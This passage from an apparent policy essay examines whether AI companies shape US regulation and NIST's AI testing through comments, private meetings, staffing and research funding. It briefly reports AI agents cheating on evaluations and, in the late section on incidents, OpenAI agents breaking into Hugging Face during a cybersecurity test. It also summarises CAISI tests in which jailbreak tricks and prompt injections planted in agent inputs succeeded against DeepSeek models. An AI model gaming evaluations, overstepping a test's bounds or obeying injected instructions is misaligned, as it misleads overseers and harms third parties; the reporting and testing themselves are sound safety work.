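Some of the definitions would also cover ordinary participation. Lobbying means any communication to an official intended to influence a decision, so every comment sent to NIST would count. "Playing victim" includes telling a regulator that its rules are unfair, whether or not they are. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, call something capture only if the outcome is against the public interest. Birhane and colleagues write that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs", and that it cannot show whether any mechanism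 affected a rule. They still want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which may be right, but the 249 instances can't establish that.

### Whether safety claims divert oversight

Several of the experts interviewed in 2024 thought that voluntary safety policies could shape later regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues more generally that technologies companies present as protective can also weaken legal constraints on those companies. For example, a firm may argue that encrypted data is no longer personal and so falls outside privacy law. The paper argues that evaluations can influence laws that do not exist yet.

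According to Yew and Judge, companies promise to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, which implies that the tests are reliable. But the companies also tell governments that the science of testing is immature. OpenAI called evaluation practices "nascent" in reply to a 2023 request for comment and wanted the government to help develop them. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" when he wrote about SB 1047, a California bill on the most advanced models. Governments, universities and companies then put money into better tests. This research makes voluntary commitments look more rigorous, so a binding law seems less urgent.

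The two claims are partly compatible. A company can consider a test good enough to decide when its own model needs safeguards and still not want the law to lock that test in, as EU law did with the smoking-machine test for cigarettes. But a company that considers its tests too immature for legislation should be equally cautious when it tells the public that a model has passed them.

Yew and Judge do not argue that the safety techniques necessarily fail. Their evidence consists mainly of statements that fit the theory, so it does not show that a government dropped a rule because of these claims. Anthropic's 2026 comment on AI agents fits the theory less well, because the company was open to some regulation of measurement.

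### The complaint that firms play down severe risks

Other critics think companies say or do too little about the worst dangers. Jacob Coxon, who used to work at Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote in 2026 that the industry understands the potential risks but is going ahead anyway, according to PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, had outside reviewers grade nine companies. The industry's weakest area was its plans for keeping very capable systems under human control, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Four of the nine did not answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers judged them largely on the companies' published material.

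Companies differ a lot in what they say publicly about extreme risks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) recorded that xAI published nothing about them as a company, although its chief executive, Elon Musk, had put the chance of AI going bad at 10–20%. The Institute also quotes a November 2025 statement in which OpenAI wrote that it treats the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic. Yet Carvão and colleagues had classed OpenAI's comment on the Action Plan, sent earlier that year, as accelerationist. Read alone, the comment would make OpenAI seem less worried than the later statement does.

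Companies can also stress a severe risk without asking for rules. Dozens of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed an open letter warning that AI-run cyberattacks would threaten hospitals and water treatment plants. They wanted governments to pay for cyber defence. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, replied that a threat this serious calls for binding rules on the companies, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*.

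The two complaints lead to different expectations about how a firm will behave:

| Evidence | If safety claims divert oversight | If the firm plays down severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Internal estimates of risk | No graver than its public statements | Graver than its public statements |
| Comments to agencies | Discuss severe risks and ask for research or voluntary tests | Leave severe risks out, even when the agency asks |
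| Response to a binding rule on severe risks | Accepts the danger but says the science is too young | Disputes the danger |
| Behaviour once tests improve | Finds another reason to avoid binding rules | Resists the tests or keeps bad results private |

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, points out that much of the industry fought SB 1047 even though the bill set only basic documentation and review requirements for a narrow class of models. Opposition to a bill is consistent with both complaints, so it cannot settle the matter by itself. More informative evidence would be whether a company that objected to the details later supported a bill without them.

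Internal documents would be the best evidence, as tobacco companies' files were in the dispute over smoking tests, but few are available for AI. Statements by staff are a partial substitute. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers signed a letter in July 2026. This appears to be the letter, also covered by Fortune (2026) that month, that asked Washington to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. The signatories chose to take part and did not speak for their employers, but with so many of them, it is hard to believe that the companies are unaware of the concern.

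### What meetings, staff moves and research money hide

The White House made important decisions about AI testing in 2026 without a public docket. On 4 August, staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were due to meet President Trump's advisers about voluntary safety tests for advanced models, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump White House* (2026). Techdirt, citing Axios, reported that officials planned to brief the companies on a new framework but not to publish it. Under the framework, developers can choose to submit a model to the government up to 30 days before release. Three days later, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details remained confidential.

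*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had seen the framework by September, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. It was still secret on 6 October, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported congressional demands for answers. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to release key documents, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

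Outsiders cannot check whether the companies got what they wanted in the framework, because they have neither the companies' requests nor the finished text. The evidence does not show that the companies wrote it, and officials may have only told them what the government had decided. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer could train a model to pass a published test.

Less formal contacts are harder still to trace. Experts told Wei and colleagues about private meetings, dinners and other social events with officials. According to a figure one of them cited, 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held in 2023 were with industry. In the United States, major AI companies' spending on lobbyists rose sharply in the third quarter of 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, but a spending total does not show what the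 lobbyists asked for. Wei and colleagues also cite press reports that many companies support regulation in public but much less in private. If so, their docket comments may overstate their support for regulation.

A study of agency dockets would also miss Senate hearings, even though they are public. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. The 21 people who testified came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach argues that participants presented some forms of regulation as infeasible or even anti-American, which could rule out those options before any agency asks for comments on them.

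People who move between government and industry take their contacts and assumptions with them. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Companies have also funded technical staff in congressional offices. A former staffer told Wei and colleagues that their expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to support the most extreme regulation. That could be because the staff favour industry or because they spot unworkable ideas. The experts disagreed about how much staff moves mattered.

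Private influence of this kind can also mislead anyone who uses an agency's questions to judge why a company left a topic out of its comment. Suppose a company persuades officials in a meeting to limit a request for information to cyberattacks. If the company then leaves discrimination out of its comment, a researcher may conclude that it merely kept to the subject, when it had helped to set that subject beforehand.

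Corporate research funding, like corporate donations to non-profits, can make a commenter look more independent than it is. A professor may comment as an individual, or a campaign group may cite the professor's paper, without disclosing that a company paid for the work. Several experts said that companies can give money, advisory posts or computing power to academics who already agree with them. Even critics of the industry often have such ties. One interviewee recalled asking a small group of critics at a leading AI ethics conference how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large share had.

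## From comments to funded evaluations

Public spending leaves more of a public record than private meetings do. NIST publishes its budget requests and announces some of the tests it runs, and Congress publishes the sums it approves. A researcher can therefore follow a request from a comment to a funded evaluation, or to the point where officials dropped it.

In the Action Plan docket, AI companies asked the government to test models for national-security risks, and NIST's centre now runs such tests. Civil-society groups asked NIST to test AI systems for fairness, which does not appear among the centre's tasks. Officials had settled much of the policy on both subjects before the comment period closed on 15 March 2025, so these outcomes don't by themselves show that industry's comments had more influence than everyone else's.

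### What commenters wanted tested

OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the government, overseen by the Commerce Department. Just Security, an online law and policy journal that compared about a dozen submissions, quotes OpenAI's suggestion that officials might set this up by "reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". Developers would then have a single "front door" to the government's experts on security and competitiveness. *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that OpenAI also wanted companies that adopted voluntary risk standards to have an easier path to federal contracts.

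Anthropic asked the government to keep the institute and build up its ability to test both American and foreign models. As evidence of the need, it reported that its own model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at helping with parts of biological weapons development. The company had found this through internal tests and voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes.

Google wanted NIST to continue its work on standards and security. Google also proposed an international "test once, run everywhere" norm, under which a developer's home government would run narrow security tests and other countries would accept the results.

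Groups other than the large AI companies also supported the institute, sometimes for different reasons. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit research group, wanted the government to fund it fully. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted to keep it but change its focus, partly to head off state regulation. It argued that states would write conflicting rules if the federal government had no technical standards.

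The clearest request for fairness testing came from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group. According to Just Security, CDT wanted NIST to assess "holistically and accurately" how well AI systems work and how fair they are. The group also wanted guidance on checking whether a measurement is valid.

Some industry groups also raised discrimination, which fits the Harvard finding that industry rarely mentioned it. USTelecom, the telecommunications trade association, wanted developers to face "upfront obligations" to be transparent and to reduce discrimination, Lima-Strong reported. Its members probably buy far more AI than they develop, so most of the cost of these obligations would fall on other companies. The Business Roundtable wanted access to government data partly so that developers could build less biased models. In the accounts of their comments, neither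 group asked NIST for a fairness test.

### National-security testing before the comments

Much of what OpenAI and Anthropic requested already existed. The institute had signed agreements with both companies in August 2024 to test their models before and after release. That October, President Biden issued a national security memorandum that made the institute the government's primary point of contact with private developers for voluntary testing. The memorandum covered models that could help with offensive cyber operations or with biological and chemical weapons, and models that could carry out malicious acts on their own. NIST lists a pre-release test of one model that the institute ran jointly with its British counterpart.

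OpenAI's "front door" was therefore close to a role the institute had held for nearly five months. When the Commerce Department relaunched the institute as CAISI in June 2025, it again described the centre as industry's primary point of contact. The same words were already in the memorandum, so a researcher who compared that description only with the Action Plan comments might wrongly credit OpenAI with the idea.

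The companies may still have helped the institute survive. The new administration had revoked Biden's main order on AI, and the institute had been bracing for changes since January, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The institute had also missed that year's AI summit in Paris. If officials had planned to close it and the comments changed their minds, the comments mattered a great deal, but we would see only that most of the institute's work continued. Nobody has published evidence that officials had such a plan.

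An early draft of a press release, written by late May, gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before and kept "safety" in its name. The version Lutnick announced on 3 June dropped the word. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He was criticizing the old institute's purpose, but CAISI kept that institute's main security subjects.

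CAISI's task list gives less prominence than Biden's memorandum did to models that misbehave without a human attacker. The memorandum covered models that act maliciously on their own, but the list does not include them among its examples of risks. The centre has still addressed the subject, since NIST lists a post on its research blog about AI agents that cheat on evaluations. In the submissions that Just Security describes, no company asked for the reduced emphasis, and Anthropic argued for the opposite in its 2026 comment on agents.

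Another of CAISI's tasks looks more like a response to industry. The Commerce Department says CAISI is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and Google had asked officials to fight foreign barriers to American AI. But Vice President Vance had already attacked foreign regulation of American technology companies at the Paris summit on 11 February, a month before the comment deadline.

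### What the Action Plan added

The White House published the Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Its national-security section directed CAISI to evaluate the most advanced AI systems, working with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. It also directed CAISI to examine foreign systems for backdoors and other malicious behaviour. The Plan called on agencies to recruit leading AI researchers and keep their national-security tests up to date.

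Nearly all of this was already on CAISI's list in June. The Plan gave the work the president's backing, but researchers who date the decision to July will start their comparison seven weeks too late. The comments had arrived by mid-March, so they could have influenced the June list, but so could the memorandum, the institute's existing staff and its agreements with companies.

The Plan went further on the science of testing. It recommended that NIST publish guidance agencies could use to evaluate their own AI systems. NIST, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, were to support better methods of measurement. The Energy Department and NSF were also to invest in places where people could try out AI systems under realistic conditions. According to the Commerce Department's *Artificial Intelligence* page, the Plan names NIST in many of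 its recommended actions.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that no federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth that the Commerce Department's new duties require. It proposes a separate laboratory that the department would sponsor.

### Tests of Chinese models

CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, published on 30 September 2025, compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with American ones on performance, cost, security and political censorship. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. CAISI also planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely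 to follow them as agents running on the American models.

The centre then evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. NIST has since posted items on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which another Chinese developer, Z.ai, released in June and August of that year.

Industry comments are a plausible cause of these tests. OpenAI had warned that the Chinese government could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models, and Anthropic had asked for tests of foreign systems. But China came up in nearly all the submissions that Just Security compared, from think tanks as well as companies. Officials had the same reason to worry as the commenters did, because DeepSeek had released its R1 model on 20 January, 17 days before the White House asked for comments. President Trump's order of 23 January had also made American dominance in AI the government's aim.

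Chinese models were also convenient to test. DeepSeek and Z.ai let anyone download the models CAISI evaluated, so the centre could run them on its own computers and publish the results without permission. Testing an unreleased American model requires an agreement with its developer. This difference helps explain why Chinese companies are so prominent in CAISI's published assessments of individual models, even though Anthropic wrote in 2026 that CAISI had also tested several of its models before release.

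The number of published evaluations is therefore a poor measure of what the centre tests. Selective publication may also benefit American companies, because their customers can read a government report on a Chinese rival's faults, while the full results of a test on an unreleased American model may stay private. There is a good reason for confidentiality, since a report could reveal a weakness before the developer fixes it, but the arrangement would still suit American developers even if they had never asked for it.

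The censorship tests are harder to trace to industry. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did. The closest request in Just Security's comparison came from a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, which asked the government to release versions of Chinese models altered to remove their censorship, not to test for it. The White House, however, had directed CAISI in the Action Plan to publish tests of whether Chinese models follow the Communist Party's line.

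### What became of fairness testing

President Trump's January 2025 order called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In early March, NIST sent members of its AI consortium a revised research agreement. Will Knight reported in Wired on 14 March that the revision dropped "AI fairness" and "responsible AI" from the skills NIST sought and added reducing ideological bias as a priority.

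The agreement went out before the comment deadline, so officials had begun to move away from fairness before they could have considered all the comments. The Action Plan continued in the same direction by telling NIST to remove diversity from its risk management framework. CDT's request for broad fairness testing arrived between the two and seems to have had no effect.

In December 2019, during Trump's first term, NIST published tests of 189 face-recognition algorithms, using more than 18 million photographs. Many of the algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to mistake two different people for the same person if they were Asian or African American than if they were white. NIST therefore had experience measuring how error rates differ between groups, so a lack of expertise was not the obstacle. Companies had also submitted their products voluntarily.

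Fairness is harder to test in a chatbot than in a face-recognition system, which is either right or wrong about whether two photographs show the same person. People can reasonably disagree about what a fair answer to a request for career advice would be. NIST had begun work on such problems in May 2024 with ARIA, a programme to study AI's effects when people use it in realistic settings. Fairness was one of the qualities it would examine.

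The administration has nevertheless asked for money to study something at least as hard to define. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $5 million for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". People disagree about American values too, so ease of measurement probably did not decide which tests to fund. The request is also the clearest case of funding for a subject that industry had not pressed, since few organisations of any kind had emphasised "woke AI" in their comments.

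The submission's section on AI describes NIST's aim as consistent measurement of AI systems' "performance, reliability, and security". It does not mention discrimination or ARIA. The omission shows that the agency did not think fairness would help its case for more money. It does not prove that NIST has stopped every fairness project, because a short budget justification may leave out work that continues.

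NIST has done a little more to meet one part of CDT's request. It has published a report on the statistical validity of language-model evaluations, recommending that testers adopt an explicit model for analysing their results. CDT seems to have wanted something broader. If a tester sends a hiring system 10,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, the result may be statistically precise, but it will miss discrimination that works through gaps in employment or the name of a school.

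Industry may have made it easier for officials to drop fairness by not defending it, but the known dates suggest that the administration's own aims were the main cause. In their published requests, the companies did not ask NIST to remove fairness from its work. Carpenter's test for capture would require much better evidence that industry wanted the change and brought it about.

Funding for related research outside NIST is also at risk. The president's 2027 budget would eliminate NSF's directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences. The House bill neither supports nor rejects the proposal, according to the *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, a coalition of social science associations. The Senate's report on its bill rejects it, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The directorate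 covers far more than AI, so its closure would be only indirect evidence about research on AI's social harms, but it would leave fewer social scientists with federal money to study them.

### Money and staff

For 2026, Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement. Federal Budget IQ, a budget-analysis service, reported that up to $10 million of that was to expand the work of CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre. Because the first figure is a minimum and the second a maximum, Congress protected NIST's AI work as a whole more firmly than CAISI.

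In its 2027 budget submission, NIST put the centre's existing budget at $11 million and asked for another $16 million. That would bring the centre to $27 million and raise its share of NIST's AI budget from 19% to 37%. The rest of NIST's AI work would stay at about $46 million, which the submission does not break down by type of risk.

NIST would use $11 million of the increase to test American and foreign systems quickly for their capabilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. The other $5 million would go to the work on free speech and American values. NIST expects to publish eight testing reports in 2027 with the increase and four without it. By 2029, it expects those numbers to be 12 and five.

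The request includes 34 new posts, five of them for AI evaluation scientists and two for senior specialists in offensive cyber operations. None of the job titles refers to social science or civil rights, though an evaluation scientist could work on discrimination if the centre decided to study it. About $5.9 million of the increase would pay for research contracts, other outside services and grants. Companies and universities could compete for some of that money.

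AI is the only programme for which NIST asked for an increase. It proposed cutting biotechnology research by 35% and quantum research by 32% from their base levels. The biotechnology cut fits poorly with the plan to test AI for biological threats, although NIST would keep all 150 biotechnology posts. The administration is protecting AI testing while cutting so much else that it clearly considers testing a priority, whether or not the companies encouraged it.

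NIST's spending also lags behind its budget. It had $51 million for AI in 2025 but committed $38.2 million. It expected to commit $70 million in 2026, more than its $56 million budget for that year, apparently by using money left over from earlier years. A commenter can therefore win a budget increase and still wait a year or more for the tests.

Congress has not settled the 2027 figures. The House bill would give NIST $725 million for research outside community projects, $119 million less than in 2026, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* summary puts the Senate's figure for the whole agency at $1.1 billion. Neither summary gives a sum for the testing centre. The government is running on temporary funding until 11 December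 2026, so as of early December the extra $16 million is still a request.

The centre may also get a firmer legal basis, which Anthropic and others wanted in 2025. On 25 June 2026, the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money later, but the law would make it harder for a commerce secretary to close or rename the centre.

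No published study links comments in an AI docket to an agency's budget. To show such a link, a researcher would need to know what NIST planned to request before it read the comments and what the White House changed afterwards. Agencies rarely release those budget drafts. The final submission cites the president's Action Plan as the reason for the increase, but a budget office would cite it whatever had prompted the idea.

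### The tests and guidance of 2026

On 27 July 2026, NIST announced a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. If NIST keeps the data private, developers will find it harder to train their models on the test.

TechNet, CCIA and Anthropic had all asked for better shared tests in their comments on AI agents that March. The platform may be a response, but four months is a short time for an agency to design it and collect the data. NIST also had its own reasons to build the platform, which fits its past practice. It has run contests on shared data since at least 1992, when it began comparing search systems, and its face-recognition tests used photographs that developers could not see.

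Scale made the most direct contribution by a company on 28 October, when it published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge a model's risk in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that it was the first benchmark Scale had produced through a partnership with the centre. Scale sells data and testing services to AI developers, and Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of the company in June 2025.

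There is no sign that these ties affected the benchmark, and few organisations have the money and expertise to write one. But whoever writes a benchmark decides which questions count as dangerous and how many wrong answers are too many. A company that supplies a finished benchmark can gain the kind of influence CORESTA had over cigarette testing, even if it never files a comment.

NIST's work on incidents goes back further in the dockets. In October 2026, the centre released key practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during model training and evaluation. A separate report followed on 2 November, based on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

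ITI asked NIST in 2022 for a Respond function and a shared database of incidents. NIST put neither in its framework, so a study that ended with the final text in 2023 would count both requests as failures. In 2025, three think tanks repeated the request for an incident database. NIST now lists sharing incident information as future work and cites the Action Plan as the reason for the workshop. The repeated requests may have kept the idea under discussion until the White House took it up, but officials could also have borrowed it from cybersecurity, where incident response is routine.

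Security incidents are another possible cause. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's investigation. The workshop had already taken place, so the break-in cannot explain why NIST began the work. It could have affected the October guidance, which covers model training and testing, since the break-in happened during a test.

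On 24 November the centre released its draft on measuring uplift, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A simple uplift study gives one group of people an AI model and another group only ordinary tools. If 12 of 40 people complete a task with the model and 8 of 40 complete it without, the measured uplift is ten percentage points. With groups this small, that difference could easily be due to chance, and a larger trial costs more. The centre's decision to work on something this hard to measure is a good reason to doubt that it simply tests whatever is easiest.

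Several other requests from 2025 have no clear counterpart in the centre's work. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wanted developers to take part in simulated AI emergencies. Google's proposal for home-government testing depends on other countries accepting American results, which NIST cannot order them to do. OpenAI's request for an easier path to federal contracts is at most partly matched by the centre's agreement to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, evaluate AI during procurement. That could speed up purchases, but it could also add another test for companies to pass.

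### The 2025 research plan

A smaller docket was more closely tied to research funding. On 29 April 2025, the White House science office asked how to rewrite the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which sets federal research priorities for the next three to five years. Comments closed on 29 May. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* page holds 333 responses, about one for every 30 in the Action Plan docket.

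The second set of comments was smaller, but NITRD wrote that officials would also consider comments already sent for the Action Plan, so a company that had asked for security tests in March did not have to ask again in May. The two dockets are therefore not independent evidence. If the new research plan reflects a company's request, a researcher cannot assume that the request came from the second set of comments.

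The notice also narrowed the choice of arguments by focusing on how to make the United States "the unrivaled world leader in AI", though it included human flourishing among the plan's goals. The Biden administration's 2023 version had nine strategies, including one on AI's ethical, legal and social effects, one on safety and security, and one on measurement and evaluation. It would be useful to code the 333 responses by which of these strategies commenters wanted to keep, then compare the results with the new plan and later grants, but nobody appears to have published such a study.

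Congress and individual agencies fund research, so even if the new plan closely matched the responses, it would not guarantee money for the work it describes. The president's proposal to cut NSF's budget by nearly 55%, which both chambers' bills reject, would affect university research into AI's social harms far more than a sentence in the plan could.

### Evaluation funds outside NIST

Companies also pay for evaluations, and their funding choices show which tests they support outside comment processes. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund through the Frontier Model Forum, mainly to support new ways to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The companies and several philanthropists initially committed more than $10 million, roughly what NIST's centre now has for one year.

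The fund weakens the claim that large developers want nobody to look for severe risks. It also shows that they favoured tests of dangerous capabilities well before the Action Plan docket opened, so their requests in 2025 were not simply an attempt to please the Trump administration. But a fund that depends on the companies it helps to test may avoid questions that would embarrass them. A list of the proposals it rejected might help to show whether it does, but the fund's size does not.

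Industry has also paid for research on fairness in AI. In 2019, Amazon and NSF each committed $10 million over three years to such research at universities. Both kinds of funding were voluntary, and a company can stop paying when its priorities change.

The British government has spread its grants more widely. In May 2024 it announced £8.5 million for research on protecting society from AI risks, and it later gave deepfakes, misinformation and cyberattacks as examples of those risks. The AI Security Institute opened a £5 million Challenge Fund in March 2025, mainly for work on safeguards and on keeping AI under control. That July it started the Alignment Project, with more than £15 million for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Anthropic was among the project's partners.

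| Funder and programme | Amount | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's testing centre, existing annual budget | $11 million | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical risks, and foreign models |
| NIST's testing centre, requested for 2027 | $11 million more | Capabilities, weaknesses and threats to national security |
| NIST's testing centre, requested for 2027 | $5 million more | Published evaluations, including on free speech and American values |
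| Other NIST work on AI, annual | About $46 million | Performance, reliability and security, with no division by risk |
| AI Safety Fund, initial commitments | Over $10 million | Dangerous capabilities |
| Amazon and NSF, over three years from 2019 | $20 million | Unfairness in AI systems |
| UK grants on protecting society, announced in 2024 | £8.5 million | Deepfakes, misinformation, cyberattacks and other harms to society |
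| UK Challenge Fund, 2025 | £5 million | Weak safeguards and loss of control |
| UK Alignment Project, initial funding in 2025 | Over £15 million | AI that pursues the wrong goals |

These amounts cannot be added up to give a total for each risk, because they cover different periods and most of the programmes also fund research other than evaluations. NIST's figures also combine several risks, and NIST reports no separate sum for discrimination.

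The British and American governments, despite their different politics, moved their testing institutes away from bias within weeks of each other. In February 2025, a month before the American comment deadline, the British government changed its institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Action Plan comments cannot explain either government's decision. Industry influence is still possible, since American companies lobby in London as well.
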